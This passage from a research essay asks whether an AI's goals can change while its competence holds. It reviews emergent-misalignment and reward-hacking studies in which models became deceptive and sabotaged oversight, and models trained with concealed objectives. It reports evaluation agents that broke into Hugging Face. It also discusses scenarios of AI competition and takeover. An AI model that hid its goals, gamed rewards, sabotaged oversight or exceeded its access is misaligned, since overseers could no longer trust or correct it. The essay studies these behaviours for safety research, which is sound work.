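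Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and also produced it with bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Switching therefore took little training in either direction, at least for conduct.

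It is harder to say whether the models stayed competent. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and its answers became more misaligned and more incoherent as training went on. They therefore evaluated each model at the latest point where less than 5% of its answers were incoherent. A reader who saw only the selected models might underestimate how much competence would have been lost with further training.

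Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on humanlike misalignment needs stronger evidence, report that some studies, including Betley and colleagues', found little loss on standard capability tests. But they complain that few studies have used a broad set of such tests. Some of the same researchers then helped to build one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of data known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested each model before and after. They measured the change in each kind of misconduct as

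shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before and 60% after, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose halfway from 20% to 100%. The capability figure in the table is the average score on tests of science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following.

| Model | Average shift towards misconduct | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
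|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Competence, as measured by the capability tests, mostly held while conduct changed. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores, and four of those six shifted substantially towards misconduct. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost competence, and some of Ministral's apparent misconduct may just be worse answers.

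The last column is less reassuring, because a model that can still pick the right answer in a science quiz but rambles in a quarter more of its replies has lost some competence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues think this is a side effect of fine-tuning, because the models that lost the most coherence weren't consistently the ones that shifted furthest. That seems reasonable, and it would mean the extra training caused the loss, not the new conduct itself. They also scored misconduct only in coherent answers, so the figures for a model like Qwen3-8B cover fewer replies, which may be unrepresentative.

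Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case. Its average shift was small, but its shift on deception was 0.425, with almost no loss of capability or coherence. Models already counted as deceptive in roughly half to two-thirds of their answers to these questions, so this is a rise of perhaps 13 to 23 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Its unusual design let the fine-tuning adjust only some of its parts, which may fully explain the result, though it might also be that some newer models are harder to corrupt.

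It is unclear how far these results concern goals. A model that recommends robbing a bank may simply be answering as a villain would, without having acquired any lasting aim. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misconduct in fine-tuned models. They suggest that fine-tuning draws on something the model already represented. This fits the earlier evidence that very small updates can redirect a pretrained model, and it suggests that several characters can share one set of skills. The finding provides no evidence about goals so unusual that no character in the training data has them.

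The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers, depending on which model acted as judge and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless tastes in areas such as art, and found misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers. So part of what looks like a new goal may be a general weakening of earlier training. The comparison models that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift, which reduces this worry.

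In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task also starts behaving badly elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to try to get a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. One part of a model's conduct seems to be hard to change without changing other parts, which is a different problem from losing skills. If that is general, a developer might find it easy to make a capable model broadly good or broadly bad, but harder to give it an odd combination of aims, such as writing sabotaged code while being honest about everything else. This would limit which goals ordinary fine-tuning can produce, even if every resulting model kept its skills.

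### Aims that training produced by accident

Models can also become broadly misaligned when nobody supplies harmful examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this in the kind of training developers use for real products became misaligned more broadly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made their model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

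Both results show that training a model for one purpose can also change its behavior in other ways. It is harder to tell whether its goals changed while its competence held, because reward hacking makes the usual measures of competence unreliable. A model that cheats on its coding tests will score well whether its ability has risen or fallen. To find out, one would have to compare its scores from before and after training, using tests it could not cheat on.

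In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents used their skills for a goal that nobody had assigned, but this doesn't show that skills and goals are separable, since the same training may have produced both.

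### Models with hidden objectives

Developers have also added aims on purpose. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to hold a hidden objective so that researchers could practise uncovering it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. Some flatter users or promote themselves, while others oppose AI regulation or secretly favour a particular country. All 56 showed their assigned behaviour more strongly than the original model.

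Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the models for side effects and found that they kept, on average, 95.4% of the original model's performance across four tests of instruction-following. The models also sometimes stated as fact things they had no information about, went off topic or made inappropriate remarks. Goals again varied while competence mostly held. These results don't show that the new goal in particular caused the loss because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, training on any narrow set of examples can have similar effects.

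However, the new aims were fairly undemanding. A model that flatters its users still has to answer their questions, so nearly everything it learned about answering questions remains useful. In one version of the training, the researchers made half of the example conversations ordinary to keep the model's behaviour otherwise normal.

Some of the aims may hardly have taken hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its trained behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. If a model barely acquired a new aim, the fact that it kept its skills is weak evidence that skills survive a change of aim, so capability tests would be more informative if researchers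 ran them on models that had passed a check like this.

### Preferences that grow more alike

The best-known evidence that goal content correlates with competence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted each model's choices with a utility for every outcome, which has an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

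P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x averages one unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Higher-scoring models had more coherent preferences and contradicted themselves less. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases where such a cycle was possible. Taylor's argument predicts this growing consistency, but the content of the preferences changed too. More capable models had preferences more similar to one another's and were more averse to gaining power by coercion.

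Of all the evidence from trained systems, this fits the restriction reading best, since it looks as though capable models are crowding into one region of the space of goals. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data. If larger models absorb the same text more thoroughly, their preferences may converge for the same reason that their beliefs about geography do. Armstrong's convergence would require capable AIs to end up with similar goals however people trained them, and a set of models trained in similar ways can't show that. A better test would compare equally capable models trained on very different text and feedback. (The shared preferences weren't especially wise either. GPT-4o valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others.)

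Mazeika and colleagues also changed one model's preferences directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to agree with a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement on questions it hadn't trained on rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, the share of answers that matched the model's own highest-rated option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so its tendency to act on its preferences declined a little. That share is the closest the experiment comes to a competence score, but it doesn't measure general ability. A pattern across models evidently didn't prevent the researchers from changing this one's preferences, though the model was small and already agreed with the assembly on most questions.

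Several later studies question whether such preferences amount to goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same approach with seven models and confirmed that the preferences are coherent, predicting 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if the piece won. Judges chose pieces written for an outcome the model ranked highly over pieces written for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have written better and the judges would have noticed.

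The models did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the outcome had some effect. That may reflect training to avoid harmful requests, though, and Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without consulting each model's own ranking.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty predict its actions much better than the preferences it states. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various things, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, but it does suggest that a coherent ranking in one question format may not carry over to another.

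Another problem with treating the correlation as one between goals and competence is that giving the same answer when a question's wording or order changes is itself a skill. Models that do well in exams are probably better at it, so part of the rise in coherence may simply be a rise in competence. The growing similarity could have a related cause if weak models answer partly at random, since random answers don't resemble one another. Researchers could check this by comparing only models that are about equally consistent and seeing whether the more capable ones still agree more about what they prefer.

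## Would an AI handicapped by an unusual goal still outperform humans and rival AIs?

Fairy-Stockfish is clearly weaker than the original Stockfish at ordinary chess, but the difference would hardly matter against the best human player, because both programs are hundreds of Elo points stronger than any human. An AI with an unusual goal could likewise fall behind other AIs and still be far ahead of people.

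Humans are easier to outperform than rival AIs because they don't improve much from year to year. Suppose an AI with a convenient goal could match the best human engineers with 1 unit of computing power, and developers have 1,000 units. They could then build an AI that outperforms the engineers with any goal that multiplies the computing power needed by less than 1,000. With a tenfold penalty, the AI would do as well as one with a convenient goal and 100 units. But a rival with a convenient goal and the same computing power would make full use of all 1,000 units, so an AI whose penalty makes no difference against people could still lose to other AIs.

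An AI's advantage over people will also differ from skill to skill. It might be enormous in arithmetic and almost zero in persuading officials. If the AI's plan requires both, even a small penalty in persuasion could ruin the plan.

### Chess without a knight or a rook

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, run versions of it that give odds to people on the website Lichess. These games are an example of a machine outperforming humans despite a large handicap.

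Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of two matches in which Leela started without a knight. Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes a match Leela played without a rook against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

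| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time for the human | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (ordinary network) | David Navara | fast games | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight (specialized network) | Awonder Liang | fast games | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes | 18 | 8 | 5 |

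(In the last three rows, players also got a few extra seconds for each move, or 30 in Jerusalem.)

Nakamura had done worse when Leela started without a knight, losing 14 to 2, but he drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. In a 2026 public challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

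People do much better against Leela when they have time to think. The grandmasters who played three-minute games had an average rating of 2714, and Leela performed against them like a player rated 2909. The Jerusalem players averaged 2166, which is strong but well below grandmaster level, and Leela performed at only 2321 while still playing at its usual fast speed. From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. The best humans are rated higher than both, so with enough time they should beat a machine with either handicap.

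The results also come from the project itself, and the online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games against a version that offers many handicaps, suggests two reasons. Players who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while those who keep losing keep playing. Players also tend to copy Leela's quick pace, which makes them play worse than they would against a person. The Jerusalem tournament avoided some of these problems by offering prize money and bringing the players to one place.

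### What odds chess leaves out

Starting a chess game without a knight means having fewer resources, so it is more like trying to take over a market with less money than one's competitors. An agent handicapped by entanglement would have all its resources but lack good shortcuts for using them.

The two knight matches come closer to that situation. Leela played Navara using a strong network for ordinary chess, then played Liang, whose rating was almost the same, using a network trained for games with a missing piece. Its score rose from 30% to 68%, a gain of roughly 280 rating points. That estimate is very rough because it rests on 24 games against two different people. Still, the Leela Chess Zero project credits the new network with a tremendous improvement, which suggests that Leela had been losing partly because its heuristics didn't fit its situation, and that training largely fixed the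 problem.

Leela has made similar progress without a rook. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) gave the new rook-odds version an expected rating of 2300 to 2500 in moderately fast games. By the end of 2025, it was beating grandmasters by wide margins at that speed. Some of what it learned for one handicap also helped with another. Leela had no network trained for queen-for-knight odds, so it played that challenge with one trained to play without a rook.

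But Leela's final goal in all these games was still checkmate. The matches show how well it plays when its heuristics don't suit its circumstances. An agent whose heuristics don't suit its goal may do better or worse.

Chess is also an unusually favorable setting for a handicapped machine. Leela is given the full board position and the exact rules, and it had played more than a million public odds games by December 2025. An AI competing with people in the real world couldn't rehearse the whole contest beforehand. Its opponents could also spend months on a decision, work together, change the rules or switch it off.

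Humans could also use other AIs, and odds chess gives no reason to think a handicapped machine would beat those. Leela's developers train it against a bot that imitates strong human players, so it learns to set traps that people fall into. A post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, describes the odds bots as optimized against strong humans and weak engines. If Leela started without a knight against an engine as good as itself, it would probably lose nearly every game.

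### How long a penalty would last

Developers can afford more computing power each year, so a penalty that multiplies an agent's cost by a constant factor works like a delay. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in September 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, by one common estimate threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly reduction at about sixfold, but with a range from 1 to 50.

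Suppose the two together multiply effective computing power by G each year. An agent that needs P times as much as the cheapest agent will then reach the same level of capability later by

delay in years = log P / log G

| Yearly growth | Tenfold penalty | Thousandfold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no progress in algorithms) | 17 months | 4.3 years |
| 15 (threefold progress) | 10 months | 2.6 years |
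| 30 (sixfold progress) | 8 months | 2.0 years |
| 250 (fiftyfold progress) | 5 months | 1.3 years |

If AIs with convenient goals overtook human engineers in January, an AI with a tenfold penalty would overtake them around that November, assuming fifteenfold annual growth. A thousandfold penalty would delay it by less than three years.

Growth might slow down, because part of the increase in computing power comes from developers spending more money, and they can't keep raising their spending at the same rate indefinitely. If effective computing power only doubled each year, a thousandfold penalty would last ten years. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help with every goal equally. If researchers mostly found better ways to train AIs for common goals, an agent with an unusual goal would benefit less, and its delay could be closer to the figures in the first row.

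A penalty that grows with capability causes a growing delay. In the earlier example, where the penalty doubled with each step in capability, fifteenfold annual growth would let the most efficient agent take a step about every 10 months and the unusual agent about every 13. The unusual agent would be about two and a half years behind at step 10 and more than five years behind at step 20. It would still overtake people eventually, because their abilities change little, but it would fall further behind its rivals for as long as the pattern continued.

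### Slightly behind or hopelessly behind?

Xu and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much such a disadvantage would matter in competition between AIs. They considered a case where developers find that their AIs have learned to pursue high scores in training. The developers can see inside the AIs well enough to make some of them pursue human values instead. These modified AIs then have to compete with others that still have the goal they were trained for.

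Kokotajlo didn't expect enough competition for this to be a serious problem. He thought that people with such good tools could probably modify all the AIs that mattered, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu replied that efficiency would matter a lot even if competition was only moderate. He was also imagining a gap much wider than tenfold, more like the gap between somebody who has only support vector machines and somebody who has stochastic gradient descent. (Support vector machines are an older method of machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to train modern neural networks.)

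A tenfold disadvantage might put an AI ten months behind. But someone limited to support vector machines could spend far more than ten times as much and still not produce anything like a modern language model. Xu's comparison therefore implies a disadvantage that grows until nobody has the resources to overcome it.

That seems too pessimistic for most goals. An AI with a new goal might lack the right heuristics but would still know how to learn, so it would be more like a developer who has stochastic gradient descent but hasn't finished training. AlphaZero, which learned three games with the same algorithm, suggests that such a developer can catch up when the goal provides clear feedback. Xu pointed out that human values don't, so his argument is stronger for the goal he and Kokotajlo were discussing than for one like making paperclips.

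Kokotajlo's answer also depends on developers modifying every relevant AI. If a single company refused, perhaps because its unmodified AI was earning more money, the modified AIs would have to compete with it after all.

### Copying a rival's strategy

There is a more general argument that an agent's goal shouldn't matter much in a competition for resources. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts with a world in which an AI that doesn't share human values controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving human purposes.

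Christiano credits Taylor with an argument for this conclusion. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each able to gain influence as effectively. All 100 competitors are then in the same position, so each should expect the same final share. Since the shares add up to the whole, the AI should expect 1% and the humans 99% between them.

By the same reasoning, an unusual goal would not put an agent at a disadvantage. If the best way to gain resources is to build solar panels and mine asteroids, an AI that wants paperclips can do that just as well as any other AI and turn those resources into paperclips later.

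But the argument assumes that every competitor is equally effective, which anyone who believes in a penalty denies. It shows that if an agent with an unusual goal has the skills to copy its rivals, the goal need not put it at a disadvantage while it gathers resources, but it can't show that the agent has those skills.

The most obvious of several known exceptions is that people can't copy a plan too complicated for them to understand, so they would need their own AIs that were as capable as the rival and reliably worked for them. Even those AIs might be much better at pursuing some goals than others. An AI with a goal that is easy to measure, such as profit, could then pull ahead of an equally powerful AI whose goal was for people to live good lives.

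Another exception arises when competitors can destroy what they are competing for. Suppose a war over a planet would kill everyone on it but leave nine-tenths of its metal usable. An AI that wants only the metal would lose a tenth of what it cares about, while one that wants the inhabitants to live would lose nearly everything. The first could therefore credibly threaten to start a war, and the second would have to make concessions to prevent it.

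The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related worry in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Even if people learned to give AIs whatever values they wanted, good values might lose out to "locust-like" ones that favor growth and power for their own sake. An AI that cares about beauty or preventing suffering may want to use some of its resources for those purposes now, while one with locust-like values can reinvest everything.

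None of these exceptions is a particular problem for strange goals. A paperclip maximizer can count paperclips, has no inhabitants to protect and doesn't need to make any paperclips until it has defeated its rivals. A more humane AI could be at a disadvantage in all three respects. If competition between AIs penalizes some goals, those may be the goals people would most like an AI to have.

### Would competition favor intelligence for its own sake?

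*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, argues that competition would eventually remove narrow goals like making paperclips. The claim is about agents that survive, improve themselves and compete in complex environments. Among them, those that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world should have a systematic advantage. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that aims such as acquiring resources and becoming more capable are what selection turns agents towards, whatever goals they started with. The long-run winner would then be an agent that wants more intelligence for its own sake. (It might be no kinder to humans than the paperclip maximizer.)

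An agent that directly values understanding and control is supposed to have an advantage because it doesn't need ongoing effort to keep a goal like making paperclips intact as it learns and changes itself. It can use that effort elsewhere.

An older post, Berglas's *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, tells a simpler version of this story. Several superintelligences make paperclips until a random error makes one of them forget that goal and care only about continuing to exist. No longer burdened by making paperclips, it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once it falls, it won't stand up again by itself.

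The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer can seek intelligence as a means to making paperclips, as Yudkowsky said about curiosity. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts this but says it doesn't settle which agents will last, because an agent that pursues knowledge for the sake of paperclips might still lose to a rival that never has to think about paperclips.

How soon it would lose depends on how much the goal slows its growth, which the essay doesn't estimate. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the one that values only intelligence doubles its resources every year. If a narrow goal reduced the other agent's growth from 100% to 90% a year, that agent would have half as much as its rival after about 14 years. If the goal reduced growth only to 99%, this would take about 138 years.

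The handicap might also stay the same size while the agent grew. Suppose both agents start with 1,000 units and double what they have each year, but one must also use 1 unit a year to remember what a paperclip is. It would never be more than about 0.1% behind. Some handicaps probably do grow with the agent, such as the work of checking that millions of copies still share its goal. But an agent that valued intelligence would also have to check its copies, since they might start to value something else.

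Actually making paperclips would use far more resources. In the discussion under *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, one commenter doubts that a paperclip maximizer could keep up with an AI that puts everything into becoming more powerful. Another replies that this depends on how patient the maximizer is. If it cares as much about paperclips in a thousand years as about paperclips today, it can put everything into growth until it has no serious rivals. Competition would then eliminate impatient agents, such as those that only want a few paperclips by Friday, but not every agent with a strange goal.

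Valuing intelligence for its own sake could be a disadvantage too, because thinking takes energy and time. A commenter under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the world, and that humans could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. That is fair, but it shows only that intelligence is useful when it brings more control. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake might keep thinking when it would gain more by building another factory, whereas an agent that treats intelligence as a means would stop and build the factory.

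So even if competition selects among goals, it isn't clear which one it would favor. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that it would favor the pursuit of intelligence, Berglas expects it to favor mere existence, and Carlsmith worries that it would favor growth and power.

Readers of the 2026 essay also objected that hardly anybody holds the belief it attacks, which is that a self-improving AI will probably keep a simple goal it happened to pick up in training. Yudkowsky's thesis is about which minds somebody could design, including in a universe with no competitors, and writers who accept it have long discussed how an AI's goals might change as it learns. The essay's defenders answered that people do use the thesis more loosely, citing an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took it to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The sample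 is small, but some people evidently hold this looser belief. The selection argument is relevant to that belief but doesn't challenge either the weak or the strong form of the thesis.

### One early winner

Selection also needs time and competitors. An AI that gained control of the world before any rival was strong enough to resist could prevent others from arising, so a narrow goal would face no competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the real crux, but argues that such an AI would still need great intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. The paper also argues that it is contradictory to imagine a mind that is reflective enough to take over the world but never notices its goal was an accident of training.

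These answers don't show that the AI would change its goal. It could be as intelligent as its position required because that would help it make paperclips. It could also notice where its goal came from and still care about it, just as people still love their children after learning that evolution made them do so.

Berglas's better answer is that competition could continue inside the winner. A very large AI would consist of many parts running on many computers, and a part that became better at getting resources for itself might take over the rest. But the AI would have a strong reason to prevent this. It could store copies of its goal in several places and shut down any part that began to pursue something else. It is hard to say whether this would work for millions of years, but the AI wouldn't need that long to make a great many paperclips.

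A penalty does make it harder for an agent with an unusual goal to become the early winner. If it costs ten times as much to build as an agent with a convenient goal, and developers start on both at the same time, it will be finished about ten months later, assuming fifteenfold annual growth. By then, the other agent may already have won. The unusual agent could still come first if its developers had far more resources than anyone else, or if nobody had built a capable agent with a convenient goal.

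An AI with a goal that seems strange to people could also come first if it acquired that goal by accident in training and learned its skills while pursuing it. Its heuristics would already suit the goal, so it might have no handicap, while an AI that developers had deliberately redirected towards human values might start ten months behind.

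## Can the search inside a trained AI be pointed at a new goal?

Developers could avoid much of that delay if they could change an AI's goal without training it again. In 2022, Wentworth suggested a way to do this, which people usually call retargeting: change what a trained system's internal search aims at, but keep the search itself. He assumed that developers would have very good tools for seeing what a neural network represents and computes. With those tools, they would:

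1. find the process inside the AI that searches for plans
2. find the AI's own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends
3. connect the two, so that the search looks for plans that do well by that concept

Suppose an AI that runs a travel agency has learned to pursue high customer ratings. To get them, it had to learn what makes a good holiday, so it already has that concept. After the change, the planning that used to produce high ratings would produce good holidays. (The two usually coincide, but an AI that wants ratings might do better by faking them.)

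Wentworth says that pointing the search at a new goal would completely solve the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers chose. They would still have to choose the right goal, and if the AI had no ready-made concept of it, they would have to express it using other concepts the AI has. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He thinks the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

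The plan requires the AI to contain a search and a usable concept of the new goal. The search also has to take its target from a separable part of the system, so that changing the target changes nothing else. The heuristics that make the search fast have to keep working after the change. If the AI's skills are entangled with its original goal, the last two requirements may not hold, and a sufficiently entangled system might not have a distinct search at all.

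### A search that accepts many goals

Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that does well at it, however the process works inside. Many of his readers understood "search" more narrowly, as producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. A general-purpose search needn't solve every possible problem. It covers only planning, so an agent needs other abilities to gather information and carry the plan out.

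He argues that such a process can exist because people will take on almost any job. He describes a man whose job involved a wide variety of tasks over a couple of years. The man did most of them only once but still did them decently, so he can't have had a separate set of learned shortcuts for each. But the man presumably kept the same final goals throughout, as did the people who controlled the simulated tank.

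Wentworth adds that most people don't use this ability much. They mostly act on stored answers and, if pressed, aren't sure what they would want to search for. He thinks somebody with the right tools could lock a person's search onto a single target, but that person would then pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human. Shah expects that retargeting an adult human wouldn't be easy even with full access to the brain.

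Wentworth argues that training will favor one compact search over many separate mechanisms. This holds only if the network can represent such a search and the training environment contains varied problems. A system that meets the same few problems repeatedly could do well by memorizing what to do.

### The outermost call

Shah doubted that the AIs people should worry about would contain a search of this kind, and he saw difficulties even if they did. A search that only ever has one goal will probably fill up with shortcuts for that goal. If the search accepts many goals, some other component has to choose them, so changing the current goal would achieve very little because that component would soon set another. Developers would have to change that component, or cut the search out and use it alone, which would work only if the part that designs the heuristics came out with it.

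He asked whether Wentworth meant to replace the component that chooses with a fixed concept, such as human values. If an AI would still work well after that, why wouldn't training already have done the same with a fixed concept of reward?

Wentworth answered that the search chooses most of its own targets, by calling itself on smaller problems. Suppose a woman in Los Angeles wants to attend her sister's wedding. Her search might run like this:

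- attend the wedding
  - get to Seattle
    - get to Sacramento
      - buy petrol

If somebody changed every line to "make paperclips", she would never buy petrol. She wouldn't make many paperclips either, because making them also requires solving smaller problems, such as finding wire. Wentworth would change only the top line, which he calls the outermost call, so the search could still set whatever smaller targets the new goal required.

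Shah conceded that a trained program could plausibly have this design, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected more problems to appear once somebody filled in the details. For example, he wasn't sure where the concepts would be in such a system. He also still thought that search would play only a small part in real systems.

The answer deals with Shah's question about training, since training may well have fixed the outermost call, which Wentworth wants to replace. But a neural network's calls aren't listed in order, so researchers would have to distinguish the outermost call from a smaller one that lasts a long time, such as "get to Seattle". Language models may be harder still, because much of their aim comes from the prompt. Replacing that aim might change only one conversation and leave in place whatever makes the model follow prompts.

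### Editing the plans of game-playing networks

An early experiment used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, but that often headed for the top-right corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for where the network represented the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 grids of numbers had high values where the cheese was. When they set a single number in one of those grids to a large value, at a spot they chose, the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

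To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues calculated the average probability of each correct move on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, an agent has about a 1% chance of making ten correct moves in a row, although it can recover from mistakes. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

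This is a large effect for such a small edit, but it hardly changed the agent's goal. The edit changed where the network registered cheese and left its response to cheese the same, so the agent went roughly where it would have gone if the cheese had been there.

Later work found actual planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game with no built-in model of it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity how it would later move onto each square or push a box off it. The predictions formed routes, which the network extended forward from the boxes and backward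 from the marked squares, and seemed to revise when they turned out to be blocked.

The researchers then made levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. They edited the network's activity to remove the short route from its plan and start it on the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range across the network's three layers.

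| Route that the edit changed | Success with directions learned by probes | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

So the network could competently carry out a plan that somebody else had chosen. (Random edits may sometimes have worked because disrupting the short route was enough.) But Bush and colleagues changed only the route, not the network's goal, which was still to get every box onto a marked square.

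*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design plans. Some of its weights detect boxes and marked squares and start a piece of a route beside them. Others extend each piece in the direction a box would move, or cut it back when it hits a wall. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and multiplying the extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

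Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that pursues goals by internal reasoning. This supports Wentworth's assumption that training can produce a search, at least in a game that demands planning. Much of this search also looks usable for other goals. The weights that extend a route reflect how boxes move, which would be the same if the goal were to push every box into a corner. Switching to that goal might mainly require changing the weights that start and stop routes at the marked squares. Neither team tried this, so it is unclear how well the network would play afterwards.

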